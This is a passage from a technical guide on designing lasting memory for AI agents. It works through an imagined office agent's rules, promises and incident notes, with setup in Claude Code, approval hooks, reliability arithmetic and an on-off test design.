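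A version history lets an overseer see when a note changed and restore an earlier version. Ding and colleagues call this kind of rollback the rarest capability in the systems they surveyed. Rollback has to cover more than the note itself, because the agent may have copied a false permission from the note into a summary or already acted on it. The log should therefore show which decisions relied on each note, so that someone can review them.

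Rollback can also remove useful records. Suppose an agent stores a false belief on Monday, and on Tuesday a user forbids it to contact a customer. Restoring Sunday's memory would remove both the false belief and the restriction. The harness should keep restrictions outside the part of memory that it restores, or apply them again afterwards. Ding and colleagues also count rollback as a possible target for attackers, so ordinary agents shouldn't be able to trigger it.

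A shared system can protect privacy by keeping each user's records separate when it searches. *What should AI forget?* (2026) proposes a common rule for storing information in lasting memory. Systems should distinguish what they use in the current conversation from what they keep, disclose what they keep by default, and give users a lasting way to change those defaults. A user who asks an agent to forget a conversation should not have to repeat the request whenever the product's interface changes.

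Deleting a private message at a user's request can conflict with the need to investigate incidents, because the overseer may lose the evidence for an approval the message contained. One compromise is to remove the message but keep a record that an approval existed, which action it covered, when it ended and who deleted the text. The harness can also keep personal details out of these records from the start. For example, the record of an agent's permission to book travel on a company card needs to include the spending limit but not the card number.

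## A worked memory design and how to test it

Suppose a small consultancy uses an agent to handle its email and shared files, and the agent must remember three things throughout November 2026. On the 2nd, the office manager tells it never to email clients without approval. On the 3rd, in an email she has approved, it promises to send a client a report on the 20th. On the 4th, it saves an old copy of a budget over the shared version, erasing a colleague's morning of work.

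The office is imaginary. The design combines measures that helped in separate experiments, but nobody seems to have tested them together.

### The three entries

| Field | Rule | Promise | Incident |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text | "Never email clients without approval" | "We'll send you the October report on the 20th" | "Before saving to a shared folder, check whether the file has changed since you opened it" |
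| Source, added by the harness | Office manager, message of 2 November | The agent, email to the client of 3 November | The agent's draft, confirmed by the head of finance on 5 November |
| Scope | Every address outside the company, including calendar invitations | The October report, for this client | Every shared folder |
| Trigger | Any outgoing message | 9:05 on 18 and 20 November | Any save, move or deletion in a shared folder |
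| Action | Show the manager the draft and the recipients, then wait | On the 18th, draft the report and ask for approval. On the 20th, send it | If the file has changed, save a copy under a new name and tell the owner |
| If blocked | Keep the draft and do other work | Warn the manager before the deadline | Leave the shared file alone |
| Closes | When the manager withdraws it | When the mail log confirms delivery, or the client cancels | When someone confirms that file locking works, though the record stays |

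The rule covers every outside address because the agent can't always tell who counts as a client. It includes calendar invitations because they usually reach people by email.

The promise has two dates because the rule also applies to the report. If the only reminder came on the 20th and the manager was away, the agent would have to break either the promise or the rule.

The incident entry contains the precaution and leaves out the mistake, which the agent might copy. The full account, with both versions of the budget, goes in a separate record.

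The "if blocked" row gives the agent an alternative to carrying on when it is blocked. OpenClaw recommends a similar field for its standing orders, along with scope, triggers and the actions that need a person's approval.

### What brings each entry back

If a program can detect the trigger, the harness should bring up the entry automatically. A clock can detect the 20th, and the harness can detect a save because it runs the save tool. If no program can detect the trigger, a short entry should stay in view and a long one should go in a store that the agent can search.

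The page the agent always sees therefore contains the rule in full and one line each for the promise and the precaution. The line about the promise matters if the client writes on the 12th to ask for the report early, because no timer will fire that day. The agent searches for the incident record, last month's report and old correspondence when it needs them.

| Link | Rule | Promise | Incident |
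|---|---|---|---|
| Record | The harness copies the manager's words | The agent proposes an entry and the manager confirms it | The agent drafts the precaution and the head of finance confirms it |
| Survive | A file that the harness reloads after compaction | A scheduler outside the conversation | The harness's own settings |
| Consult | Always in view | The reminder arrives on the 18th and 20th | The harness checks before each save |
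| Match | The harness reads the recipients' addresses | The clock reaches the date | The harness compares the file with the version the agent opened |
| Act | The harness holds the message until the manager answers | The agent writes and sends the report | The harness blocks the save, and the agent saves a copy |
| Close | The manager withdraws the rule | The harness checks the mail log | The head of finance ends the precaution |

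The promise depends most on the agent. It has to notice that it made a promise and then write a report on the 18th, which a timer can't do. A second model could check each outgoing email for promises, much as the recorder described earlier picks out users' rules.

### Setting it up with current software

In November 2026, Claude Code could do most of this. The rule belongs in CLAUDE.md, the project's main instruction file, which survives compaction. But according to Anthropic's guide to Claude Code's memory, if the manager says "remember never to email clients without approval", Claude saves the rule in separate notes called auto memory instead.

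Claude Code loads only the first 200 lines or 25 kilobytes of the index to those notes, and Claude opens the detailed notes when it decides it needs them. Most subagents, the helpers Claude can pass work to, don't receive the notes at all. The manager should therefore ask Claude to add the rule to CLAUDE.md.

The list of open promises changes too often to keep in a fixed file. A hook, a small program that the harness runs at a set point, can supply the list instead. Anthropic's reference page describes a hook that runs at the start of each session and again after compaction, which lets the hook load the current list each time.

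A developer building an agent from scratch could use Anthropic's *Memory tool*. Claude requests each change to its notes, and the developer's application carries it out. The application can therefore refuse to edit the manager's rule, or reject a promise that has no date. Anthropic also recommends deleting files that the agent hasn't opened for a long time, but rules and open promises should be exempt.

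The reminder for the 20th may never fire. According to Anthropic's page on scheduled tasks, a reminder set within a Claude Code session fires only while the program is running and idle. If someone closes the program on the 19th and resumes the session on the afternoon of the 20th, the reminder isn't restored, because its time has passed. A daily check wouldn't solve this, since recurring tasks expire after seven days.

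The scheduler fires a reminder when either the day of the month or the day of the week matches, so a reminder set on the 3rd for "Friday the 20th" would fire on Friday the 6th.

A cloud task is safer because, according to Anthropic, it runs even when the computer is off. But auto memory stays on one machine, so the cloud task won't have those notes. The reminder itself should include the names of the client and the report, the location of the figures, and the fact that the email needs approval.

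OpenClaw has the same basic parts: standing orders for lasting instructions, a scheduler for dates, and hooks for events and tool calls.

### The arithmetic of the chain

Suppose that without these measures the agent records a fact 95% of the time. The note then survives 80% of the time, the agent consults it 90% of the time, matches it to the event 70% of the time and acts on it 65% of the time. The chance that all five links work is

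0.95 × 0.80 × 0.90 × 0.70 × 0.65 ≈ 0.31

Each link works most of the time, but the agent acts on the fact only about 31% of the time. These rates are illustrative, not measurements. The 31% excludes closing the entry because that affects only what happens afterwards.

The table shows the result of making one link perfect and leaving the others alone.

| Perfect link | Fact governs behaviour |
|---|---|
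| Record | 33% |
| Survive | 39% |
| Consult | 35% |
| Match | 44% |
| Act | 48% |

Fixing the last link would raise the total most because that link is the weakest. Making a link perfect divides the total by that link's old rate, so a lower rate means a larger gain. Better note-taking would add less than two percentage points.

Some measures repair several links at once. Pinning a note makes it survive and keeps it in view, which raises the total to 0.95 × 0.70 × 0.65, or about 43%. Fixing the last link alone still raises the total more. If the harness stores the note and also detects the trigger, only recording and acting can fail, and the total rises to 0.95 × 0.65, or about 62%. Adding a check that holds the action until someone approves it removes the last link too, leaving only the 5% chance that nobody recorded the rule or set up the check.

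Multiplying the success rates is correct if the developer measures each link only in cases where the earlier links worked. If the rates come from separate tests, the true overall success rate could be very different from the product. The five failure rates here (5%, 20%, 10%, 30% and 35%) add up to 100%, so if no two links ever failed in the same case, every case would include a failure and the overall success rate would be zero. If the failures overlapped as much as possible, it would be 65%, the success rate of the weakest link.

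Real failures probably overlap somewhat. For example, a remark made in passing may be harder both to record and to match. So a repair may gain less than the table suggests, because the cases it fixes may be the ones most likely to fail at the next link.

### What should not rest on memory

Suppose the design works so well that the agent follows the manager's rule 99% of the time. If it writes 100 client emails in the month, and each carries the same independent risk, the chance that it sends at least one without approval is

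1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 63%

Nobody can reliably recall a sent email, so the harness should hold each email until the manager approves it. According to Anthropic's permissions page, Claude Code, not the model, enforces permission rules. A rule can allow a tool, deny it or make the harness ask for approval first. An "ask" rule still applies if someone later adds a rule allowing the same tool.

Separating emails to clients from emails to colleagues is harder. Claude Code usually reaches services such as email through add-ons called MCP tools. Its settings files can require approval for a whole MCP tool, but they ignore rules that depend on details such as the recipient. A hook can read the recipient's address, but if it runs on a web server that the harness can't reach, by default it blocks nothing. An "ask" rule for the whole tool would still catch client emails when that happens. But the manager would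 then have to approve every message to a colleague too, because, according to Anthropic, a hook's approval doesn't cancel an "ask" rule.

A simpler solution is to give the agent two email tools. The mail server lets the first send only to company addresses, and the harness asks for approval every time the agent uses the second. This keeps the number of approval requests down, which limits what lecture slides from UT Austin call prompt fatigue. The slides suggest deciding separately what an agent can access and when it must ask for approval.

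Other toolkits have similar checks. With OpenAI's, a developer can mark a tool as needing approval, and the agent's run pauses until a person approves or rejects the call. A code example in OpenAI's Japanese guide to human intervention, *人間の介入(HITL)*, checks an email's contents to determine whether it needs approval, and a developer could check the recipient the same way.

The shared budget needs a hook that blocks the save. A note that the hook adds to Claude's context would come too late, because Claude reads it only on its next turn, after the save has gone through. If the hook denies the save, Claude sees the reason and can do something else. The reason should be a plain fact, such as "budget.xlsx changed at 10:40". Anthropic recommends plain facts for text that hooks add, because Claude may mistake an unexplained command for an attack.

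These checks cover only the routes someone thought of. An agent that can run shell commands might send an email or overwrite a file without using the usual tools, and Anthropic warns that a rule about shell commands isn't a security boundary. The shell should have no access to the email account, and the file server should keep old versions so that a colleague can undo an overwrite. Claude Code also has a mode that skips permission prompts, and administrators can disable that mode.

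The agent still needs to remember which draft it has sent for approval, or it may ask again every morning. If the client sends new figures after the manager has approved the report, the agent has to recognise that the approval was for the old version. It also needs to remember the rule itself, because the check doesn't cover messages sent through a client's own website.

A permission check runs only when the agent calls a tool, so it can block a forbidden email but can't make the agent send a promised one. If the reminder for the report fails, the agent makes no tool call and the check doesn't run. A person can serve as a backstop. For example, the harness can alert the manager at noon on the 20th if the promise is still open.

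### A test with the aid on and off

Researchers who study one patient at a time often measure performance without an aid, introduce the aid, take it away and then bring it back. If performance improves each time the aid is introduced and drops when it is removed, recovery is unlikely to explain the improvement. JA's clinicians chose not to take the aid away, on ethical grounds, but a developer can do so safely in a simulated office with invented clients.

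1. Baseline: the three entries are in an ordinary store that the agent can search.
2. Aid on: the agent also has the always-visible page, the timed reminders and the note that appears when it tries to save a changed file.
3. Aid off: the developer removes these additions but leaves the searchable store.
4. Aid on again.

Each phase covers the same simulated month, with one session for each of its 21 working days. The developer starts every phase from the same saved files and uses the same triggers, so practice can't explain any improvement. The last two phases are still useful because the provider may update the model during the test. This order of phases may work as well for agents as for patients, but that is only an inference.

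Suppose the agent acts correctly in 35%, 80%, 40% and 78% of the tests in the four phases. These invented results suggest that the aid works. If the results were instead 35%, 80%, 79% and 81%, something else probably caused the improvement. A simple before-and-after test could not distinguish these cases, because it would produce only the first two results, which are the same in both.

The baseline also shows how often the agent does the right thing without using the note. If its memory works 31% of the time and it would ask for approval half the time anyway, it would appear to follow the rule in about 66% of cases (0.31 + 0.69 × 0.5).

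Approval checks would hide memory failures, because no client email would go out even if the agent had forgotten the rule. Each denial would also remind the agent of the rule before the next trigger. For this test, the developer should replace the checks with a fake mail server that records every message and delivers none, and test the real checks separately.

| Entry | Action test | Recall question | Control |
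|---|---|---|---|
| Rule | A client asks for a quick answer | "What did the manager say about emailing clients?" | A colleague asks for the same answer |
| Promise | 20 November arrives | "What have you promised to send, and when?" | The client cancelled the report on the 12th |
| Incident | A colleague edits the budget while the agent has it open | "What should you check before saving to a shared folder?" | Nobody else has changed the file |

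In the controls, the agent should carry on and not ask for approval, send the report or give a warning. Each recall question would also remind the agent of its task, so the developer should ask it of a copy of the agent at the moment of the trigger, then discard the copy. Comparing the two answers gives the utilisation rate for each entry.

The agent must also go through compaction between the instruction and the trigger. Anthropic's *Compaction overview* describes how developers can compact a conversation whenever they choose and write their own instructions for the summary. The test can therefore force a compaction in every session. A harder version could use instructions that leave out users' rules, to see whether the rest of the design makes up for a bad summary.

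Many sessions are necessary because a short test may not require external memory. Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Anatomy of Agentic Memory*, point out that several memory benchmarks fit inside a single context window. LoCoMo, for example, has 35 sessions but only about 20,000 tokens. When a test depends on earlier sessions, memory can make a large difference. Du cites MemoryArena, a benchmark of linked tasks, where replacing an agent's active memory with a long context cut task completion from over 80% to roughly 45%.

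If the agent never fails in n independent runs, we can be 95% confident that its failure rate is below about 3/n. With 20 runs, that upper limit is nearly 14%, and it takes about 300 runs without a failure to get it below 1%.

The logs should show which links worked in each run. The developer can then replace the illustrative rates with real ones, measuring each link's rate only in cases where the earlier links worked.

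### Results that would count against the design

Before running the test, the developer should decide what would count as failure. The clearest failure would be for the agent to do no better with the aid on than with it off. Better answers to the recall questions wouldn't make up for this, because the aid is supposed to change what the agent does.

More false alarms would also count against the design. If the agent began asking for approval before writing to colleagues, or sent the report after the client had cancelled it, the extra reminders might be doing more harm than good. The acceptable number of needless approval requests depends on the office, but one per 20 routine messages might be reasonable. Sending a cancelled report is a worse mistake and needs a stricter limit.

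An average over the whole month can hide a failure near the end. If the agent follows the rule in the first week but not in the fourth, the entry isn't lasting as intended, and the logs should show whether it was still in context.

In the separate test of the approval checks, a single client email sent without approval is enough to reject the setup. The checks are meant to make that impossible, so even a low failure rate is unacceptable.

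The developer should also test a simpler version with only the always-visible page and a calendar reminder. If it works as well, the office should use it, because each extra hook is another thing that can break.
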